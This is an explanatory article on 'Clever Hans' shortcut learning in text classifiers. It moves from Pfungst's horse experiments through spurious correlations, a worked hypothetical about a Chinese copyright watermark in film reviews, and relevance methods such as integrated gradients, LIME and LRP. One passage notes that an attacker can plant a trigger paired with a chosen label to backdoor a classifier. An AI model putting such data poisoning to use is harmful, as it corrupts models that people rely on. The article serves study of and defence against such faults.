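# Clever Hans shortcuts in text classifiers and how relevance explanations expose them

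## What Clever Hans behaviour means for a text classifier

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks trained on many example texts. A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour when it makes correct predictions by relying on a cue unrelated to the task. A cue is any feature of the input that correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses it. For example, if a website's name appears mostly under favourable reviews, a classifier can score well by detecting the name and ignoring the opinions. Its users may notice the problem only when the name disappears or appears under a bad review. Researchers look for such cases with relevance explanations, which score each piece of the input by its contribution to the prediction.

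### The horse and his questioners

Hans was a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and also seemed able to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the explanation in 1907, in *Clever Hans*.

Pfungst first tested whether Hans needed the questioner to know the answer. He had Hans tap the numbers shown on a series of cards. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present knew it, so he was getting the answer from a person. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 trials (6%)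 in which he certainly could not. This showed that he needed to see the questioner to get the answer.

An earlier test with smaller blinders was misleading because Hans kept straining to look around them. In 39 of the 108 trials, no one could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

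The signal was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst checked this by controlling the movement himself. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Machine learning researchers borrowed the horse's name for models with the same fault. One was an image classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a copyright line. An experimenter can test a model as Pfungst tested the horse, by removing the cue to see whether its answers become wrong, or by adding the cue where it points to the wrong answer to see whether the model gives that answer.

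### How a classifier turns text into a label

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or parts of characters. For each token in a fixed vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a list of several hundred or more values learned in training. A stack of layers then updates the list at each position using the lists at other positions. After the last layer, the list at a single position (its "hidden state") can carry information from the whole text, so one stray token in a footer can affect the label of a long review.

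There are two common ways of getting from hidden states to a label. One is to fine-tune a model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, by training it further on labelled examples. The software puts a special marker token at the start of the text and, as in *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026), passes the marker's final hidden state to a linear layer. For each class *k* that layer computes a score, the logit:

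*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w*ₖ a list of weights for the class and *b*ₖ a constant. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Equal logits give each class 50%, a gap of 2 gives the class with the higher logit 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

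The alternative is to prompt a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model that continues a text one token at a time. The prompt contains the review and a question with lettered options, say A for positive and B for negative. The model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, describes a procedure that applies softmax to the logits of the option letters alone and takes the most probable letter as the label. Both kinds of classifier remain in use. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found that prompted LLMs often matched or beat fine-tuned BERT-type models, but judged the fine-tuned models more practical for labelling text in bulk.

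Older classifiers were easier to inspect. A logistic classifier that counts words adds a word's weight each time the word occurs, and anyone can read the weights from a list. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) lists a larger weight for "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, than for "failure". BERT and LLMs have no such list because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it.

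### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

A classifier's heavy weight on an actor's name comes from a pattern in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a cue and a label as correlated when P(label | cue) differs from P(label), meaning that the label is more or less common among texts with the cue than among texts in general. The correlation is spurious if the cue is also not part of the task.

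The word "nobody" is an extreme case. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that in SNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing "nobody" are contradictions. That is about 99.5%, although contradictions make up only roughly a third of the data and the presence of the word alone should not help to predict the label. The paid workers who wrote the sentences tended to produce contradictions by negating the sentence they were given.

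Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone adds or removes a cue and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. A shortcut is a decision rule, based on a spurious correlation, that a trained model has learned and uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, also distinguishes a correlation in the data from a shortcut in the model.

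Suppose a collection holds 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and a website's name appears in the footer of 450 positive reviews and 50 negative ones. Then P(positive | name) is 0.9 and P(positive) is 0.5, which is a strong spurious correlation. An "opinion model" that uses only what reviewers wrote about the film gives the same probability with or without the name, so its reliance on the name is zero. A "footer model" gives a positive label a probability of 0.9 when the name is present and 0.1 when it is missing, whatever else the review contains, so its reliance is 0.8. In a new collection where the name appears under half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, the correlation is gone, but the footer model's reliance is still 0.8.

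Real models show the same separation. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten surface patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI, another large inference collection, and had an LLM rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning relation between the two sentences. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, which has the same architecture and more pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when it occurred. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed and often removes several patterns together, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes.

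### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, a random portion of the collection that they kept out of training. Because the portion is random, the held-out texts resemble the training texts and contain the same cue. In the invented collection above, the footer model labels 450 positive and 450 negative reviews correctly, an accuracy of 90%. An opinion model that misjudges one review in ten also scores 90%, so the two models can't be distinguished by their accuracy. On the fresh collection, the opinion model would stay at 90% and the footer model would fall to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

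*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that performs well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, because the stars and moons differed in shape, number of white pixels and position in the frame. The network passed the ordinary test, but its performance fell to guessing when the researchers moved the objects, which showed that it had learned position. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and the proportion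 of patients with pneumonia differs between hospitals.

Held-out data can still help reveal a shortcut if they contain exceptions to it. Serrano and colleagues picked the words most strongly associated with each label, then split the test examples containing those words into those with the usual label and those without it. A model without the bias should do equally well on both groups. RoBERTa models trained on either SNLI or pairs of possibly duplicate questions did better on the examples with the usual label (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The method needs enough exceptions for a comparison, so it can't test whether a model relies on a footer that appears only under positive reviews.

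The other option is to build test data that break the correlation, but a low score on such data can have more than one cause. In MNLI, sentence pairs with many words in common are usually entailments. The HANS test set exploits this with pairs where the overlap is complete but the entailment fails, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that BERT got 12.9% of these non-entailments right, compared with 82.5% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's own held-out data. If word overlap alone drove the predictions, the two figures should be close. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, and these may cause part of the failure. A low score on unfamiliar data therefore shows that something in the model's rule does not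 transfer, but only an edit that changes the suspected cue and little else can identify what it is.

### Which cues belong to the task

The discussion so far depends on knowing which features are "no part of the task", and the formula cannot determine that. By the formula alone, "excellent" in a film review is as suspect as the website's name, because both make a positive label more likely. Matt Gardner and colleagues took a similar position in 2021, when they proposed that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since context can always reverse what a word contributes.

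*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the correct label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. By that test, "excellent" is part of the task. Evidence from models is consistent with this. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited sentiment words out of film reviews but kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than 0.01 on average, which suggests that it was responding to the praise and did not need the particular word.

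Only someone who knows the task can apply Eisenstein's test, because it is about the correct label. Removing "not" often changes that label, which makes the word necessary, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it is rarely sufficient to determine the label. A model should therefore use "not" together with its context. If it predicts a contradiction whenever the word occurs, it has learned a shortcut, even though the word is relevant to the task.

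It is harder still to decide whether a score such as "7/10" at the end of a review is a shortcut. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), changing "7/10" to "4/10" in an otherwise glowing review switched a classifier with 95.9% test accuracy from positive to negative. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) classes such scores as an artifact, a by-product of the data that a model should not depend on. One good reason to agree is that the labels may come from the ratings themselves. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment classification, used software to extract the reviewers' own ratings and convert them into labels, so a classifier that finds such a rating in the text is copying the answer. *Seeing stars* removed explicit ratings from its reviews before training. However, the score is also the reviewer's own verdict, and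 a human reader would use it. The score is part of the task if the classifier is meant to recover the verdict from everything on the page, but it is a shortcut if the classifier has to judge opinions in prose, including prose that comes without a score.

A rule that uses the website's name in the footer is clearly a shortcut, because moving the name from one review to another changes nobody's opinion of the film. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar cue. Language models grade solutions to maths problems, and the researchers append sentences such as "I think this solution is correct", which have no effect on whether the solution is correct.

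A site name or copyright line of this kind is a watermark, a visible mark of origin left in a text or image. "Watermark" can also mean a hidden statistical pattern that developers build into AI-written text so that software can identify it later. Most visible watermarks and similar cues enter a dataset by accident, because of how the data was collected. But an attacker can also plant a cue by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen label, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the trigger appears.

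## How a Chinese watermark in English reviews comes to decide the label

The documented cases of a Chinese watermark deciding a label involve image classifiers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one that recognised cartons by the Chinese characters printed across some of its training photographs. There appears to be no published text classifier with the same fault, so the following example is hypothetical.

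A team scrapes 500 positive and 500 negative English film reviews from several websites. One site adds a Chinese copyright line, 版权所有 ("all rights reserved"), to every review, and the scraper copies it with the text. That site publishes mostly favourable reviews, so the line appears in 400 of the positive reviews (80%) and 100 of the negative ones (20%). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such a correlation "sampling-induced" and gives the example of bird photographs in which only the waterbirds have a photographer's signature.

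### The best weight for the mark

A linear classifier, such as the word-counting one described earlier, adds up the weights of a review's features to get the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(positive) / P(negative). If the total is above 0, the classifier labels the review positive.

To find the best weights, assume that the line and the wording are independent given the label. In other words, the site's positive reviews use the same language as positive reviews elsewhere, and the same goes for its negative ones. Bayes' rule then splits the log-odds into three terms:

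ln [P(pos | review) / P(neg | review)] = ln [P(pos) / P(neg)] + ln [P(wording | pos) / P(wording | neg)] + ln [P(mark | pos) / P(mark | neg)]

The first term is 0 because the classes are the same size. The second is what the wording is worth; call it *s*. When the mark is present, the third term is ln (0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. When it is absent, the term is ln (0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. If *m* is 1 for a review with the mark and 0 for one without it, the whole classifier is:

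score = *s* + 2.77*m* − 1.39

The weight is 2 ln 4, or 2.77, because adding the mark replaces −1.39 with +1.39.

A mildly negative review whose wording contributes *s* = −1.0 would have a 27% chance of being positive on the wording alone. Without the mark, its total score is −2.39, which gives a probability of 8%. With the mark, the score rises to +0.39, the probability to 60%, and the label changes to positive. The mark determines the label whenever *s* is between −1.39 and +1.39, where the wording alone would give a probability between 20% and 80%. A harsh review with *s* = −4.0 is labelled negative with or without the mark.

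For reviews from these websites, 60% is the correct probability, because six in ten reviews with that wording and the mark are positive. A classifier that ignored the mark would make worse predictions for these reviews. The error appears only on reviews from other sources.

The size of the error depends on how many reviews are mild. Suppose the wording is worth +1 or −1 in half of the reviews and +3 or −3 in the other half. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on new reviews from the same sources, on reviews where half of each class has the mark, and on reviews where the correlation is reversed, so that 20% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones have it.

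| What the classifier reads | Same sources | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Wording only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Both | 88% | 73% | 58% |

The classifier that uses both the watermark and the wording labels mild reviews by the watermark and strong ones by the wording. It scores four points higher on held-out data than the wording-only classifier, so a developer comparing the two on that data would choose it.

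The best weight for the mark depends on the independence assumption. If the site's reviewers also shared favourite phrases, the wording would already provide some of the same information as the mark, and that weight would be smaller.

### When only positive reviews carry the mark

If the line appears in every positive review and no negative one, the third term becomes ln(1 / 0), which has no finite value.

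This means that an unregularised weight grows without limit during training. Training lowers a loss, which for each review is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. If a classifier reads only the mark, with weight *w* and bias −*w*/2, its loss on every review is ln (1 + exp(−*w*/2)). This loss always falls as *w* increases, from 0.22 at a weight of 2.77 to 0.0067 at 10 and 0.00005 at 20.

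When the mark appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the marked negative reviews stop the weight from growing. Each marked review moves the weight in proportion to the classifier's error on it. At a weight of 2.77, the 400 marked positive reviews have an error of 0.2 each and together push the weight up by 80 units, while the 100 marked negative reviews have an error of 0.8 each and together push it down by 80. When the mark appears in every positive review and no negative ones, there are no marked negative reviews to push the weight down.

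The growth slows as the errors shrink. With a fixed step size, ten times as many training steps add only about 2.3 to the size of each score. Developers also often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A penalty of 0.01*w² would hold the weight in this example at about 3.6.

A watermark that perfectly predicts the label also limits what the classifier learns from the wording. The weights for the watermark and the words all change in proportion to the same error, which is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the watermark has raised the probability of the correct label to 99%, the error is 0.01, and the updates to the word weights are a fiftieth of their original size. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

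### Why training picks up an easy cue first

Early in training, an imperfect cue can gain weight faster than a more reliable one if it always takes the same form. When all weights are zero, the classifier gives every review a 50% probability of being positive. Each positive review then raises the weights of its features by 0.5, and each negative review lowers them by 0.5. The watermark appears in 400 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, so its weight rises by 200 − 50 = 150 units. If "superb" occurs in 20 positive reviews and 2 negative ones, its weight rises by 10 − 1 = 9. "Superb" is the better evidence, with odds of ten to one compared with four to one for the watermark. But the watermark's weight grows about 17 times as fast because the same copyright line appears in 500 reviews, while praise is spread over hundreds of expressions.

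*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how readily a model picks it up. In experiments that varied image backgrounds, and in the accompanying theory, models could favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that a network's outputs separate the examples with a spurious feature from the rest early in training. If the feature also varies little between examples, as with a copyright line, it almost entirely determines the output for most examples.

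In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high ones, with colour as an easy additional cue. The network picked up the colour almost at once and the digits only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label, and smaller training batches weakened it. Their proofs cover a simplified case in which each example has one real feature and one shortcut, handled by separate parts of the network, whereas a review has many more features.

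*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments that put two features in perfect correlation and tested which one a model learned. The experiments used a research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one, a small Qwen3 model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. The study covered 37 features, including a planted word, a random string and a short signature line at the end of the text. A single strength value for each feature predicted which one the model learned in 92.4% of the pairs not used to calculate those values. Fine-tuned models also responded to many planted marks far more than the marks' average effect on the models' internal values would suggest.

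Adding texts with a third combination of the two features, labelled by the intended feature, led the model to classify the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. In the review example, the added texts would be negative reviews with the Chinese line. The post gives about an 80% chance that its overall account is right and a more than even chance that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

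*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models learned a spurious correlation that was no easier than the real one, so ease of learning is not the whole explanation. The survey adds that very large models may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut. In the constructed data, a model that memorised the 100 negative reviews with the mark would make no error on them, so they would stop lowering the mark's weight. Pretraining may reduce reliance on the shortcut. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to fill in hidden words can give it a more reliable signal that is at least as easy to learn from as the spurious feature.

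### How a tokenizer splits the Chinese line

A model receives the copyright line as tokens, and their number depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. English BERT's tokenizer puts spaces around every Chinese character, so the four characters become four tokens. Its vocabulary includes only a few hundred Chinese characters, and it replaces any others with a placeholder for unknown text.

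The tokenizers of RoBERTa and Llama 3 start from bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and each of these Chinese characters takes three. The first, 版, is E7 89 88 in hexadecimal, and the whole line is 12 bytes. Each tokenizer then joins byte sequences that were common in the text used to build it. RoBERTa's vocabulary comes from mostly English text and has few joined sequences for Chinese, so one character can reach the model as two or three fragments that mean nothing by themselves. Qwen's vocabulary comes from text with a lot of Chinese and can cover a common word of several characters with one token.

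With any of these tokenizers, the watermark's tokens hardly ever occur elsewhere in the English reviews, so the line is easy to separate from the rest of the text. An English notice would be harder to isolate because a word like "all" appears in a large share of both positive and negative reviews. A classifier that counts words could not give "all" a large weight without making errors elsewhere. Almost all updates to the Chinese tokens' embeddings come from reviews with the mark, and 80% of those reviews are positive, so the model can learn to link the mark with a positive label without knowing any Chinese.

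Splitting the line into tokens also spreads its weight across them. If four tokens always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, 2.77. Training that starts with all weights at zero gives each token an equal share, about 0.69. Someone reading the list of weights would then see four moderate values instead of one large one.

### Experiments with planted words

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest controlled test of this arithmetic in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They deleted every "honestly" from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars, then added the word back according to the rating. At full strength, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. For weaker versions, they multiplied these percentages by 0.8 or 0.6. One test set had the full-strength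 pattern, and another reversed it, so that every one-star review and no five-star review contained the word.

BERT, trained at full strength on 9,500 reviews, scored 63.4% with the usual pattern, 36.4% with the reversed pattern, and 54.0% on the original test reviews, which lacked the planted pattern. When trained at strength 0.8, it scored 54.2% with the reversed pattern. At 0.6 it scored 58.6%, 2.8 points below its score with the usual pattern at that strength.

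The large fall at full strength probably happened because BERT treated a missing "honestly" as near-proof against five stars, much as a missing mark proves a review negative in the case of 100% against 0%. At full strength every five-star review contains "honestly", but at 0.8 a fifth of them lack it. The presence of the word means the same at every strength, since 40% of the training reviews that contain it have five stars whether the multiplier is 1 or 0.6.

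BERT relied on the word less than the data allowed. No one-star training review contained it at any strength, so a classifier that relied on it fully would have misclassified every one-star review in the reversed set, a fifth of the total. At strength 0.6, BERT's accuracy fell by far less than that. An unregularised weight may grow without limit in theory, but BERT's training stopped after 15 passes through the data.

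Zhou and colleagues also varied the form of the cue. When they drew from 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking" instead of repeating "honestly", the gap between the usual and reversed patterns shrank from 27.0 points to 18.7, which fits the idea that a constant form makes a cue easier to learn. But a cue with changing words could be just as strong. In another version, reviews opened with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country for high ratings or a city for low ones. The gap was still 26.9 points on test reviews with names absent from training, so BERT had learned something about countries and cities in general.

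The larger models in the study were Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. The table compares them with BERT after training on the full-strength "honestly" cue in two datasets, Yelp and Go Emotions. Go Emotions is a collection of Reddit comments, and the researchers used four of its emotions. The figures are macro F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give every class equal weight.

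| Model | Yelp, usual pattern | Yelp, reversed | Emotions, usual pattern | Emotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.834 | 0.353 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.761 | 0.442 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.456 | 0.714 | 0.485 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but larger models did not reliably lose less. The largest model had the largest fall on Yelp, though neither of its two falls was statistically significant, so its results are weak evidence.

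Three methods designed to resist shortcuts had mixed results. One of them, A2R, selects the sentences that justify a label and classifies only those. The country and city cue, which appeared in its own sentence, barely affected A2R, whose accuracy was 50.5% and 50.1% on the two patterns. A copyright line is also separate from the review, so A2R might discard it. However, BERT was more accurate with the usual pattern, at 65.0%, and when the cue was a writing style used throughout the text, A2R's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 16.1%.

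The researchers then checked 100 Yelp reviews with SHAP, a relevance explanation method. In the full-strength BERT model, "honestly" contributed an average of +1.58 to the five-star label and −0.85 to the one-star label. Other tokens averaged within 0.01 of zero for every label.

### What newer models have shown

Fine-tuned models are still easy to steer with a planted token. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. They put a date into every training review of one class and into none of the other. At test time they put the date into all 25,000 reviews, and the model assigned 24,686 of them to the date's class. A model trained with a date in the other class assigned 24,488 to that class.

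Other results in the same study can understate how heavily a model relies on a planted cue. When the researchers planted many dates in half of the training reviews of one class, Llama 3 8B scored less than one point higher on test reviews with the dates than on clean ones. For the larger Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, the difference was 12.3 points. But the test reviews had the dates in the same class as in training, so the cue could only help. A model that is already right on 96% of clean reviews can gain at most four points, however heavily it relies on the dates. Detecting that reliance would require test reviews with the dates in the wrong class.

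An LLM that is only prompted has never seen the labels of the scraped reviews, so it would have no reason to link the Chinese line with praise unless the prompt contained labelled examples. It can still bring other shortcuts from its earlier training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they judged the patient's gender irrelevant. Swapping a single gender word changed 9.7% of the answers for the least affected disease and 53.5% for the most affected, high blood pressure.

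More recent models also pick up cues from wording. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight LLMs, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on newly written sentence pairs that none of them could have seen in training. Some pairs imitated the style of MNLI, including its negation cues, and others avoided the best-known cues. The researchers then deleted all the nouns, which removes much of what a person would need to judge the pair. The models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the seven models they tested this way did better on the pairs without the cues.

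All eight models got at least 93% of the cue-free pairs right when the sentences were intact, so they could do the task without the cues. They also used the cues when the better evidence was missing.

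## How relevance scores are computed for each token

BERT and LLMs have no list of word weights, so a relevance explanation estimates how much each token in a given text contributed to the model's prediction for that text.

The correct scores are easy to see in the constructed film reviews. In the mildly negative review that the linear classifier labelled positive, we assume that only two words matter. "Drags" contributes −1.5 to the log-odds and "fine" contributes +0.5. The mark contributes +2.77 and the bias, the classifier's constant term, contributes −1.39, for a total of +0.39 (the parts are rounded).

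Every method needs a single output to explain. With two classes, a natural choice is the difference between their logits, which equals the log-odds. For a prompted LLM, this would be the logit of option A minus the logit of option B. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explained a difference of this kind to study how models choose between a singular and a plural verb.

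### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A token has one gradient for each value in its embedding, and a method has to combine them into one score. The gradient norm adds up their sizes, either as absolute values or as squares:

*R*(token) = Σₖ |∂*f*/∂*x*ₖ|  or  Σₖ (∂*f*/∂*x*ₖ)²

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the embedding value before adding:

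*R*(token) = Σₖ *x*ₖ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ₖ

Here *f* is the output and the *x*ₖ are the values in the token's embedding. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to the token. Gradient times input estimates how much the token contributed, assuming the output would keep changing at the same rate as the embedding shrank to zero.

In the constructed classifier, each word is a single feature with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and its gradient is its weight. Gradient times input therefore scores the mark at +2.77, "drags" at −1.5 and "fine" at +0.5. The negative sign shows that "drags" counted against the positive label. The gradient norm drops the signs, giving 2.77, 1.5 and 0.5 with absolute values, or 7.69, 2.25 and 0.25 with squares. Squaring raises the mark's share of the total from 58% to 75%, which would make the other two words look paler on a heatmap.

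An unsigned score can be enough to spot a suspicious token. A signed score also shows which label the token favours, if the reader knows which output the score explains. Explaining the negative class instead of the positive one reverses every sign.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Gradients can miss a feature that determines the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives *x* a score of zero, although *x* produced the whole output.

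Gradient times input can give a low relevance score to a token that determines the prediction. Suppose a watermark appears in every positive review and no negative one, and training has raised its weight to 10, with a bias of −5. If the classifier uses no other input, the probability of a positive label is 99.3% with the mark and 0.7% without it. But the probability curve is almost flat near 99.3%, so gradient times input on the probability gives the mark a score of only 0.07. Explaining the logit instead would avoid this problem, but a network can also have flat regions in its inner layers.

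Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real text. In the example, the line passes through the steep part of the curve, and the mark's score is 0.987, the full difference between the two probabilities.

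Integrated gradients scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Completeness can also be used to check the calculation, since software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

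"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. No real token has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for a word that carries no information. The paper uses this baseline on a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required, and colours words red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. The name "charles" favoured a yes/no answer, which is a small Clever Hans cue.

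The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, illustrates this with the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). Each variable scores ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but with a baseline of (1, 0), *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1, because only *x*₂ differs from the baseline. Likewise, the Chinese line would score zero if the baseline review already contained it. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because an analyst can't tune the baseline without knowing the correct scores.

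### Deleting tokens and fitting a local model

The most direct way to score a token is to delete it, run the model again, and subtract the new output from the output for the full text. This method, often called leave-one-out or occlusion, takes one extra run per token. It gives the following results for the constructed review.

| Deleted | Log-odds afterwards | Probability of positive | Leave-one-out score |
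|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.39 | 60% | – |
| The mark | −2.39 | 8% | +2.77 |
| "drags" | +1.89 | 87% | −1.5 |
| "fine" | −0.11 | 47% | +0.5 |

Deleting "fine" flips the label, as deleting the mark does, although the score for "fine" is less than a fifth as large. Whether a label flips therefore depends on both the token and how close the prediction was to the decision threshold.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes many combinations of tokens and summarises the results with a linear model. It makes copies of the text with random tokens missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then chooses the scores φ that minimise

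Σ_z π(z) · [*f*(z) − φ₀ − Σₜ φₜzₜ]² + penalty

where *z*ₜ is 1 if the copy keeps token *t* and 0 if it doesn't, π(*z*) is the weight of the copy, and the penalty favours explanations with few tokens. The constructed classifier is already linear, so with a small enough penalty LIME would recover 2.77, −1.5 and 0.5, with the bias as φ₀. For BERT the fit is only approximate, and it depends on how the copies are made and weighted.

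LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used on a model whose weights are secret. However, it must run the model many times on texts with words removed, which are unlike anything in training. Sundararajan and colleagues add that these altered texts may all fall in a flat part of the model's function, where LIME, like a gradient, can miss a decisive feature.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

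Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output and works back through the network. The output's relevance is its own value. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation:

Σ *R*(inputs) = … = Σ *R*(last layer) = *f*(*x*)

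For a linear layer, the standard formula is the epsilon rule:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ))] · *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢ is the value of input neuron *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to neuron *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the value of neuron *j* before its activation function. If two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a neuron, its value is 2. If that neuron has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive +6 and −2, which add up to 4. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when positive and negative contributions cancel.

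The constructed classifier has a single layer, so under the rule each feature's score is its own contribution (+2.77, −1.5 and +0.5). The bias contributes −1.39, which is not assigned to any token, so the token scores add up to 1.77 rather than the output of 0.39. The sum equals the output exactly only in a network without biases. The constant ε also absorbs a little relevance, and more when the total is close to zero. With ε = 0.01, the mark's score would fall from 2.77 to 2.70.

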